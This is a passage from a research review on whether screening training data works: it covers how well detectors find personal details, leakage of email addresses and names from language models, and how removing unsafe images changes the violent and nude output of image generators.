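The team used the same taggers to scrub the text and to look for leaks, so the zeros count only details that the taggers can recognise. Lukas and colleagues cite a separate evaluation in which a tagger found 84% to 93% of personal details after training on hand-labelled examples, but only 77% without them, which would leave nearly a quarter of the details in the scrubbed text.

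Newer detectors do better on standard tests. Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details in a large artificial dataset covering six languages. Even that recall would leave about 250,000 of the 12.6 million email addresses in the Pile. de Bourcy and colleagues also tested the filter on short English sentences, some with a clue such as "This is my home landline number" and some with only the detail itself:

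| Kind of detail | Found with a clue before it | Found without a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 96% |
| Private person's name | 99% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 32% |
| Date, such as a date of birth | 89% | 22% |
| Home or other private address | 41% | 21% |

The filter therefore finds names fairly well but often misses the addresses that make a name dangerous to reveal. It also misses some details in unusual formats. When the digits in phone numbers and similar details were written as words, the filter found 67% of them.

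Its performance also varies by language. On short sentences with a clue, it found 96% of the details in English, but between 72% (in Turkish) and 82% in eleven other languages. The true gap may be smaller, because the model card also reports 86% for what seem to be the same English sentences.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports an independent test of the filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages, with much lower scores. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 for email addresses, 0.76 for phone numbers, 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. Many errors were false alarms. On most of the datasets designed to test for personal details, the filter found 70% to 85% of the details, but only about a third to a half of what it flagged was correct. A name counted as correct only if the filter marked its exact start and end, so some of these errors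 would matter little when removing names from data.

On general text from encyclopedias and news, the filter scored 0.03 for names in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi. Many people named in such text are probably public figures, whom the filter is supposed to ignore, but that can't fully explain the low scores, because the filter scored 0.40 on the English version. OpenAI's own tests on artificial text showed far better results for languages with related scripts, with the filter finding 89% of details in Russian and 86% in Arabic. A developer who scrubs a multilingual corpus would need to test the filter on samples from it.

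People with unusual names could also get much less protection from scrubbing than a detector's average recall suggests. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. If a name appears on 50 pages and a detector with 90% recall misses names at random, about five copies would remain. If the detector doesn't recognise the name, all 50 could remain. The number of remaining copies matters because Lukas and colleagues found that a detail appearing twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often.

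Fine-tuning can fix some of these failures. On a set of artificial legal and medical questions, Privacy Filter initially found 80% of the personal details, and 96% after fine-tuning on a tenth of the available training examples. It also became much more precise, partly because it had learned which details are labelled as personal in that dataset.

### Scrubbing compared with rewriting

Removing names and addresses does not always make a record anonymous, because a patient may be the only person in a town who takes a certain drug. A scrubber that looks for a fixed list of details will leave the drug's name in the record, whereas a language model could rewrite the record and change anything that seems distinctive.

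Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared the two approaches. They generated 5,000 artificial medical records and added 100 more, each with an invented patient and an invented drug, such as "Mabsartinib". They repeated these extra records between 1 and 64 times. They then fine-tuned two recent open-weight models on differently treated versions of the data and measured the probability each model assigned to the invented drug when prompted with either the start of the record or a question about the patient.

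Privacy Filter removed names and addresses but left drug names in the records. When records were repeated many times, models trained on the scrubbed versions leaked drug names about as much as models trained on the originals. Models trained on records that had been rewritten with an instruction to preserve every medical fact generally leaked less. Telling the rewriting model to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible alternatives worked best. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, leakage stayed low even for records repeated 64 times, and the fine-tuned models predicted new medical records only slightly worse than those trained on the originals.

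This comparison puts scrubbing at a disadvantage because the team measured leakage of drug names, which Privacy Filter does not try to remove. The scrubbed records also no longer linked the drug to the patient's name, so a leaked drug name would identify someone only if the drug itself, or the rest of the record, pointed to one person. The experiment therefore shows that scrubbing leaves distinctive facts behind, but it provides little evidence about whether scrubbing protects names.

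Rewriting can also introduce errors that these measurements may not capture. In one of the team's examples, the rewriting model replaced "Mabsartinib" with imatinib, a real cancer drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. This protects the patient, but a model trained on many such records could learn false medical associations.

Zhao and colleagues also tested differentially private training, which leaves the text unchanged and limits how much any one example can alter the weights. It protected the drug names well, but the models learned less from the records than they did with most other methods. In the earlier tests by Lukas and colleagues, the same approach cut the share of extracted details from 23% to 3%.

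### What happens to the details that remain

Even if a developer removes every copy of Maria Rossi's address, the removal may affect other people's privacy. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues studied this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), using GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Each address appeared once, and the team checked that the original model did not already produce it. They then gave the fine-tuned model 25,000 prompts, each made of ten tokens from a random web page, and searched the output for addresses from the training data.

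They first trained ten models on different shares of the addresses, starting with 10% and adding another 10% each time. The software chose each token at random from the 40 most likely. The model trained on half of the addresses output 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them output 283, about five times as many.

The number of addresses extracted increased partly because models trained on more addresses had more to leak, and partly because the original addresses became easier to extract. The model trained on the full set output over seven times as many addresses from the first 10% as the model trained on that 10% alone. The same pattern appeared in 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger set. When the software always chose the most likely token, the number extracted still rose substantially, but no faster than the number of addresses in the training set.

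This suggests that removing some people's addresses also protects the people whose addresses remain, but the team's second experiment complicates that finding. They removed every address they had managed to extract, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts. The removed addresses stopped appearing, as one would expect if the model had memorised them, but the new model output addresses that the first one had not. The team removed those too, and another set appeared. It took four rounds before the prompts produced no more addresses.

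The removals eventually stopped the leaks in this test, but first they exposed addresses that had seemed safe in an earlier check. The final count of zero leaks applies only to these prompts and to software that always chose the most likely token. In other tests, choosing tokens randomly extracted up to 800 times as many addresses.

Borkar and colleagues think the newly exposed addresses had already been close to leaking. They were more predictable to the first model than addresses that never leaked. To check whether the new leaks were due to chance, the team trained five more models on the original data. The models trained after a removal leaked more new addresses than these controls in all five comparisons.

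These controls used the same starting weights and data order as the original model. They rule out random differences between runs on identical data, but they may not rule out other effects of removing text. Deleting addresses shifts the text that follows, so the model sees different stretches of text together during training. The team found that removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, so some of the effect may come from any change to the data. Replacing the deleted addresses with harmless text of the same length would help to separate the effect of removing them from the effect of shifting the text.

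A third experiment examined addresses that the model did not output soon after seeing them but did output later in training. The team found 177 of these and suspected that later text containing similar names had triggered them, as when training on other people called John makes one particular John's address easier to extract. They removed later passages that contained the names in these addresses and repeated that stretch of training. Only 10 of the 177 addresses could still be extracted.

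Overlapping names probably explain much of this, but perhaps not all. In a smaller test, the team repeated the later training with entirely fresh data, seven times for each of four such addresses. On average, the address became extractable in only 36% of those runs. Many of the 177 might therefore have disappeared after any large change to the data. Removing matched text without overlapping names would show how many.

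A privacy check covers only the version of the model that was checked. After deleting someone's data on request or training the model further, the developer needs to check for leaks again, including leaks of data from earlier stages of training.

### The onion effect

The idea that removal exposes a new layer of people comes from earlier work on image classifiers. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues used a standard set of 50,000 small labelled images. Their attack was designed to tell whether a given image had been in a model's training data, not to reproduce the image. This is possible because models often respond differently to images they were trained on. Unusual or mislabelled images were the easiest to identify.

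The team set the attack to be very cautious, so that it wrongly identified only 0.01% of images that had not been in the training data. At that setting, it correctly identified 1.5% of the images that had been. The successes were concentrated among the 5,000 most vulnerable images. If the attack simply ignored those, its success rate on the other 45,000 was 0.1%. Removing the 5,000 images should therefore have improved privacy by a factor of

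1.5 / 0.1 = 15

When the team actually removed them and trained new models, the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images. The improvement was

1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5

which Carlini and colleagues describe as roughly twofold. Images that had been safe became vulnerable once the more unusual ones were gone.

Each classifier took only 16 seconds to train, so the researchers could test this result more thoroughly than is possible with large language models. They trained 200,000 classifiers to measure how vulnerable each image was, and two independent halves of that set gave almost identical scores. The attack stayed about as successful when they removed 5,000 random images or the 5,000 least vulnerable ones, so having less data was not the cause. Removing duplicate images did not eliminate the effect either.

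The authors suggest that an item is unusual only relative to the rest of the data. If a town's tallest resident moves away, someone else becomes the tallest. Removal still improved privacy more than twofold, but the experiment shows that a developer who estimates the benefit only from how vulnerable the removed items were will expect too much.

### How much is really memorised?

The experiments so far count a detail as leaked if it appears both in the training data and in the model's output. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many such matches are guesses based on the prompt. They propose measuring how much of the answer the prompt already contains. For a prompt p and a target detail s, the overlap is

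c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

where LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the two share, and |s| is the length of the target. Both are first converted to lower case and stripped of spaces and punctuation. For an email address, the formula is applied separately to the part before the @ sign and to the domain name, without its ending such as ".com". The final score is the average of the two, weighted by length.

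Take the prompt "name: Maria Rossi, email:" and the invented address maria.rossi@hutch.example. The prompt contains all ten letters of "mariarossi" in order and none of the five letters of "hutch". The overlap is

(10 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 0.67

If her address were mr1974@hutch.example instead, the longest run shared with "mr1974" would be a single letter, so that part would score 1/6. The overlap would be

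(6 × 1/6 + 5 × 0) / 11 ≈ 0.09

A model that outputs the first address may have done little more than copy her name, but a model that outputs the second has almost certainly seen that address before.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters on personal details in 32 languages from the models' pretraining data. They first prompted each model with the 100 tokens that preceded a detail in the original document. The largest model completed 527 email addresses correctly, or 1.08%. The average overlap between an address and its prompt was 0.90 for these addresses and 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. The model recovered almost no addresses with an overlap below 0.5, though one exception, in Belarusian text, shared nothing with its prompt.

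The phone numbers it recovered mostly followed the same pattern. In many cases, the preceding text contained a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits.

High overlap does not prove that the model guessed, because it could have memorised an address that was also easy to guess. The team's strongest evidence is therefore that, at the same level of overlap, the models reconstructed details absent from the training data about as often as details they had trained on. If the models were relying on memory, they should have done noticeably better on the training data.

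When a prompt gave only the person's name, or the name and a phone number, the largest model produced the right email address in 0.06% of cases. About four in five of those were Gmail addresses, usually made from the person's name. The team also asked the models to list personal email addresses or phone numbers. The largest model produced 140 addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that occurred in its training data, about 0.3% of those it generated. Some of the email addresses were public contact addresses beginning with "info" or "service", and some of the phone numbers may have matched by chance. Luo and colleagues call this leakage negligible, but a few of the matches could still be private.

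### What guessing means for the dispute

If most correct addresses are guesses, tests that count every match overstate what removing individual records can achieve. A developer could delete Maria Rossi's page and still see the model output maria.rossi@hutch.example, but that would not mean the deletion had failed. Screening one person's data cannot prevent such guesses, as critics of screening would expect. But guessing is one of the less worrying ways a model can produce an address, because anyone who knew Rossi's name and employer could make the same guess, and they could not tell from the model's output whether it was right.

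The case for removal is strongest for details like mr1974, which a model has to memorise. Luo and colleagues found very few of these in the models they tested, but their study covered only pretraining. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models on a much smaller dataset, in some cases going through it three times, which makes memorisation more likely. Their prompts were random snippets of web text, so they would seldom have contained such details.

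Guessing could still have inflated the counts, because a model could write a name and then build an address from it. Some of the addresses in its output were not in the training data, and counting how many of these belonged to real Enron employees would show how well it could guess. The removed addresses disappeared from the output, which suggests that guessing was not the main explanation, at least in the removal experiment.

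Subramani and colleagues found far more apparent memorisation in pretraining. They took 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network) from the Pile, and gave models trained on that dataset up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The largest model they tested, Pythia-6.9b, reproduced 13.6% exactly. Its rate was 19.6% for email addresses, 14.2% for IP addresses, and 3% to 5% for phone numbers. A much smaller model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% overall.

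They did not control for clues in the prompts, so the 19.6% may include many guesses. The low rate for phone numbers is consistent with this, because a name gives no hint of a phone number. The rate for IP addresses is harder to explain this way, although some may be standard addresses that appear in many documents. The two teams also used different training data, and the Pile may contain more repeated text.

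Luo and colleagues report that their conclusion also held for Enron addresses in GPT-J-6B, another model trained on the Pile, which suggests that clues matter there too. Scoring the 483 details for overlap would take little effort and would show how much of the disagreement the clues explain. Until someone does that, 13.6% is better read as an upper estimate of memorisation for that test than as the share of leaks that scrubbing would prevent.

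### From email addresses to names

None of these studies, and apparently no other published work, compared two models trained from scratch on the same text, one with personal names and one without. OLMo's developers removed some personal details from their pretraining data and Pythia's did not, but the two model families differ in too many other ways for a fair test. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning older or small models and counting email addresses.

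Names might behave differently from email addresses. They are usually shorter and appear in many more contexts, so a model has more chances to learn them. They are also harder to attribute to one person. In a fine-tuning experiment that is among the few direct tests, Wang and colleagues masked the names of invented authors. The results suggest that removal greatly reduces the output of names that a model could learn only from the masked text.

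Planting invented people in a pretraining corpus would give a clearer answer. An experimenter could vary how often each person appears, scrub one copy of the corpus with an ordinary detector, and train a model on each copy. Prompts with little overlap would limit guessing, and distinctive invented names would rule out fame and most coincidences as explanations. The experimenter could also check whether the names the model produced were the ones the detector had missed.

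Even a favourable result would cover only pretraining. Companies may also fine-tune chatbots on conversations in which users describe their illnesses or legal disputes. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) study attackers who know a user's name and try to recover other details from such a model. Their method distinguishes guesses from details the model learned about that person. It compares the probability of a date of birth after a prompt about the person with its probability after a general prompt such as "The date of birth is". A common date is likely after both prompts, but a date learned from the person's conversation should become more likely when the prompt includes the name. They find that even limited knowledge about a user can make recovery considerably easier. A developer who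 scrubs the pretraining data but fine-tunes on unscrubbed conversations could therefore introduce private details into the model.

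## Violent scenes: can a model depict what it was never shown?

Screening should do less to prevent violent scenes than to protect private addresses, because a model may be able to compose violent scenes from harmless pictures. The best experiment so far supports this. When researchers removed every image that a safety classifier flagged in a training set of about eight million, the rate of nude outputs fell by 40%, but the rate of violent outputs fell only from 5.5% to 5.0%, which could be due to chance.

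### Two early models

Before that experiment, most of the evidence came from released models. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes an image generator that OpenAI released only in a small, screened version. The researchers collected several hundred million web images and removed pictures of people, violent objects such as weapons, and some hate symbols. They then tried prompts designed to make the screened model draw people, and never got a recognisable one.

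The filter for people worked well but may have missed some. The team tested it on 1,024 images and found no people in those it had passed. A sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of about 0.3%, which would leave hundreds of thousands of pictures of people in the training data.

GLIDE suggests that removing nearly every picture of something from the training data can stop a model from drawing it, in harmless scenes as well as violent ones. The paper gives no rate of violent outputs, so its test doesn't show whether removing pictures of weapons reduced that rate.

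The comparison with unscreened models did not isolate the effect of screening. The team had trained an unscreened model of the same size, but on a different collection of images. The screened model was also worse at drawing orange triangles and recycling symbols, which the team had not removed from its training data. The team thought the screened model's smaller dataset was the likely reason.

GLIDE learned its own text encoder instead of using a ready-made one. The team also steered the screened model with CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP had been trained on unscreened data, and the combination produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The results were of roughly the same quality when CLIP steered another public image model, so CLIP was probably the main source of the unwanted content.

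The second model is Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released in late 2022. Its developers used an automatic detector to remove sexual images from the training data. According to Microsoft's catalogue page for one version, the filter used a conservative cut-off, an unsafety score of 0.1. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the filter by saying that no critic had explained why a model should include both sexual content and images of children, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. He was worried that a model trained on both could combine them.

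The filter also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1 a few weeks later.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) compares Stable Diffusion 1.4 with version 2.0, whose training data had been screened to remove sexual images but not violent ones. On 4,703 user-written prompts likely to produce unsafe images, the share of images that two classifiers flagged fell from 35% to 29% for sexual prompts but went from 43% to 44% for violent ones. For prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body", the share of nude images fell from 36% to 12%. These results are consistent with screening affecting only the kind of content it removes.

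Later tests found that the filtered models could still produce nudity. *MACE* (2024) calls the improvement minor, because a detector still found 586 exposed body parts in images from version 2.1, compared with 743 from version 1.4. However, those counts include armpits, bellies, feet and male chests. Without them, the count fell 36%, from 320 to 205. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images when the prompt used explicit words, but still drew nude women when the prompt only named certain art styles.

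These comparisons can't show how much of the change came from screening. Stable Diffusion 2 had a new text encoder and a different training set, and nobody had filtered the encoder's training data for sexual content. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque attributed the drop in explicit images to the cleaned data, and the model's new difficulty with celebrities and artists' styles to changes in how it encodes data.

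### One model, seven datasets

Friedrich and colleagues avoided these problems by training the same image model on seven datasets. They changed only the images and captions, and kept the model's design, settings and number of training steps the same. The model had 1.2 billion parameters and used flow matching, with a ready-made text encoder, T5-Gemma.

The 7.94 million images came from three public collections of pictures made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a model that checks images against a nine-category safety policy, flagged 96,000 of them as unsafe. To raise the share of unsafe images in some datasets, the team added copies of the flagged images, in equal numbers from each category. The smaller datasets were samples of the full one.

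Each trained model then produced 10,000 images. Of the prompts, 1,000 were ordinary and 9,000 were unsafe, with 1,000 for each category. LlavaGuard was the main judge:

| Images in dataset | Flagged images | Unsafe share | Unsafe output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million (unaltered) | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
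| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

Across the four full-size datasets, raising the share of unsafe images always raised the unsafe output rate, though the last increase was small. LlavaGuard had also screened the training data, so its scores alone would be weak evidence, and the team scored the generated images with three other judges as well. Removing the flagged images from the unaltered dataset lowered the unsafe output rate by 19% according to LlavaGuard and by 16% to 23% according to the others.

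Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. When the team retrained three of the full-size models with a different seed and tested them on 4,000 of the prompts, the results stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the first ones. In another set of runs, five models trained without flagged images averaged between 14.5% and 19.3%, compared with 21.6% to 22.0% for five trained on the unaltered dataset. These averages may be unreliable, because the published table has identical figures in its first row and first column, which suggests a copying error.

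### Proportion or number?

The design can separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from that of their number. Two of the datasets contain the same 96,000 flagged images, one among 7.94 million images and the other among a million. The unsafe output rate was 20.6% for the model trained on the first and 26.2% for the model trained on the second, which suggests that the number alone does not determine the rate. When the number of flagged images fell from 96,000 to 12,100 but their share stayed at 1.2%, the rate hardly changed, at 20.6% and 21.5%.

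The model trained on only 100,000 images was an exception, with a rate of 23.5%. Its training used each image about 256 times, and its outputs were less varied than those of the other models.

A higher proportion of unsafe images also means that a model processes more of them during training. In the usual training, each model processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats. About 310,000 of those were unsafe at a share of 1.2%, compared with about 2.5 million at 9.6%. To test whether the proportion or the number of unsafe images mattered, the team trained a model with an unsafe share of 0.6% for twice as long, which doubled the number but kept the proportion the same. Its unsafe output rate was 18.8%, compared with 18.4% after the usual training. Doubling the share instead, with the usual training, raised the rate by 1.6 percentage points. The evidence favours proportion, though it comes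 from a single long run.

A developer could therefore lower the rate by adding harmless images as well as by deleting unsafe ones. But dilution takes many images. The larger of the two datasets with 96,000 flagged images had about seven million more harmless images than the other, and the model trained on it still had a higher unsafe output rate than the model trained without any flagged images.

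Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a fitted curve, with both p and q in per cent:

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The fraction is zero when p is zero, one half when p is 1.2 and close to one when p is very large, so q rises from 16.6% towards a ceiling of about 27%. The curve is only a rough guide, since at an unsafe share of 1.2% it gives 21.9%, which is higher than the 20.6% measured for the full-size model because the fit includes the smaller datasets.

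A filter that finds half of the unsafe images may deliver less than half of the benefit. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowered the unsafe output rate by only 0.9 points, while removing the last 1.2% lowered it by 4 points. Within that last 1.2%, removing the first half of the flagged images seems to have helped less than removing the second half. On the smaller set of 4,000 prompts, the rate fell from 20.0% to 18.4% after the first half was removed, and to 15.6% after the second.

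### How large is the benefit?

The paper's "17-fold amplification" makes the effect of the training data look larger than it is for a typical developer. The figure is the 20.6% unsafe output rate divided by the 1.2% unsafe share of the training data. But the rate was already 16.6% with no flagged images in training, so those images account for only about 4 of the 20.6 points. The ratio also depends on the test, in which 90% of the prompts were unsafe. On ordinary prompts, the same model's rate was 0.9%, lower than its 1.2% unsafe share.

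The second summary is that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from unsafe prompts. This compares the dataset with no flagged images with the one in which the team had raised the unsafe share to 5%:

(28.2 − 18.3) / 28.2 ≈ 35%

A developer who screens the unaltered dataset would start from 22.8%:

(22.8 − 18.3) / 22.8 ≈ 20%

The 35% figure would suit a developer whose collection really was 5% unsafe.

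Screening made no measurable difference on ordinary prompts. All seven models had unsafe output rates between 0.5% and 1.5%, and the model with the lowest rate had an unsafe share of 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that screening has an effect only when users ask for unsafe content. Their test is too small to establish this, because each rate is based on only 5 to 15 flagged images. Reliably detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 ordinary prompts per model.

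Screening also had little effect on image quality. FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, was 28.1 without the flagged images and 27.9 with the unaltered dataset (lower is better). Measures of how well images match their captions and how much people would like them hardly changed. These averages could hide losses in a few related subjects, such as surgery or war photography. The filter removed only 1.2% of the images, whereas the broader filter for Stable Diffusion 2 made it harder to generate people.

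### What remains after screening

Friedrich and colleagues tried several changes to find out where the residual rate of 16.6% comes from:

| Change to the screened model or its data | Unsafe output rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
| Remove images flagged by any of the four judges | 13.6% |
| Train on real photographs instead | 23.1% |
| Use CLIP as the text encoder | 14.7% |
| Use SafeCLIP as the text encoder | 9.6% |
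| Triple the size of the model | 16.3% |

The first possible explanation for the residual rate is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images. At least two of the other three judges flagged 1.0% of the images it had passed. Friedrich and colleagues consider that far too little to explain the residual rate, but their argument is weak, because in their own main experiment an unsafe share of 1.2% added 4 points.

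Missed images seem to explain some of the residual rate, but probably not most of it. The four-judge filter is a better test of this. It removed another 14.7% of the images, and the rate fell by 3 points. In a comparison of two datasets of 769,000 images each, the stricter filter lowered the rate by only 1.5 points, from 15.3% to 13.8%.

In a check using real photographs as training images, the residual rate rose to 23.1%, so it was not peculiar to AI-made images. This doesn't mean real photographs are riskier in general, because the photograph dataset also had different subjects and captions and was less than a fifth of the size.

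The text encoder clearly affects the rate of unsafe output. SafeCLIP is CLIP trained further to unlearn unsafe concepts, so CLIP is the fairest comparison. With CLIP and the unaltered dataset, the unsafe output rate was 18.5%. Screening the images lowered it to 14.7%, switching to SafeCLIP lowered it to 13.0%, and doing both lowered it to 9.6%. In this experiment, changing the encoder helped slightly more than screening the images, and the combined reduction was close to the sum of the two separate reductions.

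Friedrich and colleagues also tried to remove unsafe content directly from T5-Gemma's encodings. They calculated the average difference between its encodings of unsafe and safe prompts and subtracted that direction from every encoding, but the rate didn't fall. This shows only that the problem doesn't lie in a single direction. An encoder could spread a concept such as violence over many directions, and SafeCLIP's training changed much more than one direction.

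Classifier errors may also explain part of the residual rate. A quarter of the way through training, when image quality was much lower, LlavaGuard flagged 29% to 34% of the images from models trained without unsafe pictures. By the end it flagged about 16%. A classifier may mistake malformed bodies for injured or naked ones. LlavaGuard passed about 99% of the images made from ordinary prompts, so it doesn't flag images at random, but unsafe prompts may produce more borderline pictures. The team doesn't report having people check the outputs, which would show how many of the 16.6% a person would call unsafe.

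The team ran 256 prompts 16 times each through a screened model. It found that 57% never produced an unsafe image, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did, so the residual rate doesn't come from a fixed set of prompts that always produce one. About 43% of the prompts produced an unsafe image at least once in 16 tries. If every prompt had the same 15.6% chance on each try, that figure would be 93%, so some prompts are clearly much more likely than others to produce unsafe images.

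### Is it composition?

Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the image network combines individually safe images into unsafe ones, because missed images, AI-made training data and a single direction in the encoder do not explain the residual rate. The inference is reasonable, but they never test composition directly, and they haven't ruled out judging errors or the rest of the encoder's influence.

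A model could also learn to depict violence by extending themes in images that passed the filter. A labeller may pass a boxing match, a film-style sword fight or a soldier aiming a rifle. A model trained on thousands of such pictures would need to go only slightly further to produce an image the labeller would have rejected. A stricter filter could do more to prevent this than to stop a model from combining a kitchen knife with a family portrait.

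Creţu and colleagues came closer to a direct test with their pictures of children wearing glasses, although some images of children had got through their filter. A cleaner test for violence would use a scene that needs two rare elements, such as a particular tool and kind of wound. The experimenter would train one model on pictures of both elements but never together, and another without any pictures of the wound. If only the first model could draw the scene, it must have combined the elements itself. A check that needs no new training would take the violent outputs of the existing screened model and search its training data for the most similar images. If those were fights and battles, the more likely explanation would be where the labeller drew the line on violence.

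### Violence compared with nudity

The results for separate categories show that violence responds differently from nudity. The output figures are shares of all 10,000 images:

| Category | Share of the 96,000 flagged images | Outputs at 0% unsafe share | At 1.2% | At 5% | At 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 6.42% | 7.11% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.06% | 5.07% |
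| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.70% | 3.88% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 0.99% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.82% | 0.60% |

Violence accounts for 30% of the unsafe outputs that remain after screening, more than any other category. Removing the flagged images from the unaltered dataset lowered the number of violent outputs from 547 to 498. Sampling error alone could shift that difference of 49 by about 60 in either direction, so the true effect could be zero. Outputs containing nudity fell from 454 to 271, a drop far too large for sampling error to explain.

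Violence does respond to larger changes in the data. When the unsafe share increased from 0% to 9.6%, violent outputs rose by 2.13 percentage points, almost as much as nudity (2.36) and more than sexual content (1.49). Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless call nudity and sexual content the most sensitive categories. They base this on rank correlation, which measures how consistently outputs rise with the unsafe share, not how much they rise.

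The two categories differ mainly in when the rise happens. Nudity gained 1.83 of its 2.36 points by the time the unsafe share reached 1.2%, while violence gained only 0.49 of its 2.13. A model seems to learn most of what it can about nudity from a few nude pictures, whereas violent outputs keep increasing as the team adds violent pictures. A developer with a typical dataset may achieve little by removing the violent images, but letting their share grow would increase violent outputs.

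One possible reason is that the unaltered dataset contained only about 14,000 violent images, under 0.2% of the total, and about twice as many nude ones. But the number of images can't be the whole explanation, because the labeller flagged 36,000 images of weapons and drugs, more than in any other category, and removing them lowered such outputs by only 0.8 points.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that screening works best for things a model can draw only if its training images include them, such as a naked body or a wound, and less well when the harm depends on context, as in a scene of humiliation. Violence includes both kinds. A model may need training images of open wounds to draw them convincingly, but everything in a scene of a man raising a hammer over someone on the floor can be found in harmless pictures. The paper gives one figure for all violence, which doesn't show whether screening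 reduced gore more than fighting.

Hate and self-harm outputs changed little in absolute terms. The unaltered dataset contained only about 200 self-harm images. By adding equal numbers of copies from each category, the team raised this to more than 80,000 in the dataset with the highest share of unsafe images, but self-harm outputs rose only to 0.6%. The added images were copies of the same 200 or so pictures, and a more varied collection might have had a larger effect.

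### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures

Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four judges had passed as safe. The unsafe output rate rose in every case:

| Unsafe share in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The model trained without flagged images rose by 8.7 points, the most of these four. Its advantage over the model trained on the unaltered dataset shrank from 4 points to 1.3, so most of the benefit of screening that dataset disappeared, even though the new pictures contained nothing unsafe. The SafeCLIP model also rose by about 9 points but remained roughly 6 points below the T5-Gemma model.

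The team suggests that fine-tuning makes images more realistic, so judges recognise more of them as unsafe. It sees a similar pattern in 17 open-weight image models released between 2022 and early 2026, whose unsafe output rates rose by about 6 points a year as the models became more capable. Those models differ in many other ways, so the pattern is weak support for the explanation. The explanation also does not fit well with pretraining, during which the share of flagged images fell as the pictures improved.

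Visual flaws are another possible cause. The original fine-tuning went through the small set of pictures about 1,600 times. When the team repeated this schedule with SafeCLIP, the images deteriorated into artefacts that triggered the judge. But a schedule one-twentieth as long still raised the T5-Gemma model's rate by 8.7 points, so overtraining is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Looking at a sample of images from before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish better pictures of violence from false alarms.

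Friedrich and colleagues tested only this kind of fine-tuning. They did not test whether rewarding a model for safe images would preserve the benefit or make screening unnecessary.

### Video and text

Developers of video generators screen their data too. *Wan* (2025) describes scoring all of the model's training data for inappropriate content, and *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes a safety check on its training clips. But apparently nobody has published a controlled comparison of video generators trained with and without such screening.

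Video gives a model more ways to compose violence, because the harm can lie in the order of events. A picture of two people facing each other on a station platform is harmless, and so is a picture of an empty platform with a train passing, but a video that joins them could show a murder. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests this by giving video generators a harmless first frame and a text prompt that together can lead to an unsafe clip. A filter that checks training clips one frame at a time would miss much of what makes such a clip violent.

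Prompts can also imply a scene without naming it. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) includes prompts whose clauses are harmless separately but unsafe together, such as a butcher's shop in summer and a power cut that has lasted three days. The paper tests systems that check a video while the model generates it, not the screening of training data.

Violence may be even harder to screen out of the training data for text generators. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering reduced toxic language, but they measured insults and threats, not descriptions of violent events. A text model could learn to describe a stabbing from crime reports, history books, medical notes and novels, and a developer would want to keep most of those. Measuring how screening affects violent stories would require a separate test, with judges who can distinguish a murder mystery from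 a text that celebrates murder.

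## Biased terms: does the bias lie in the removed texts or in the balance of the rest?

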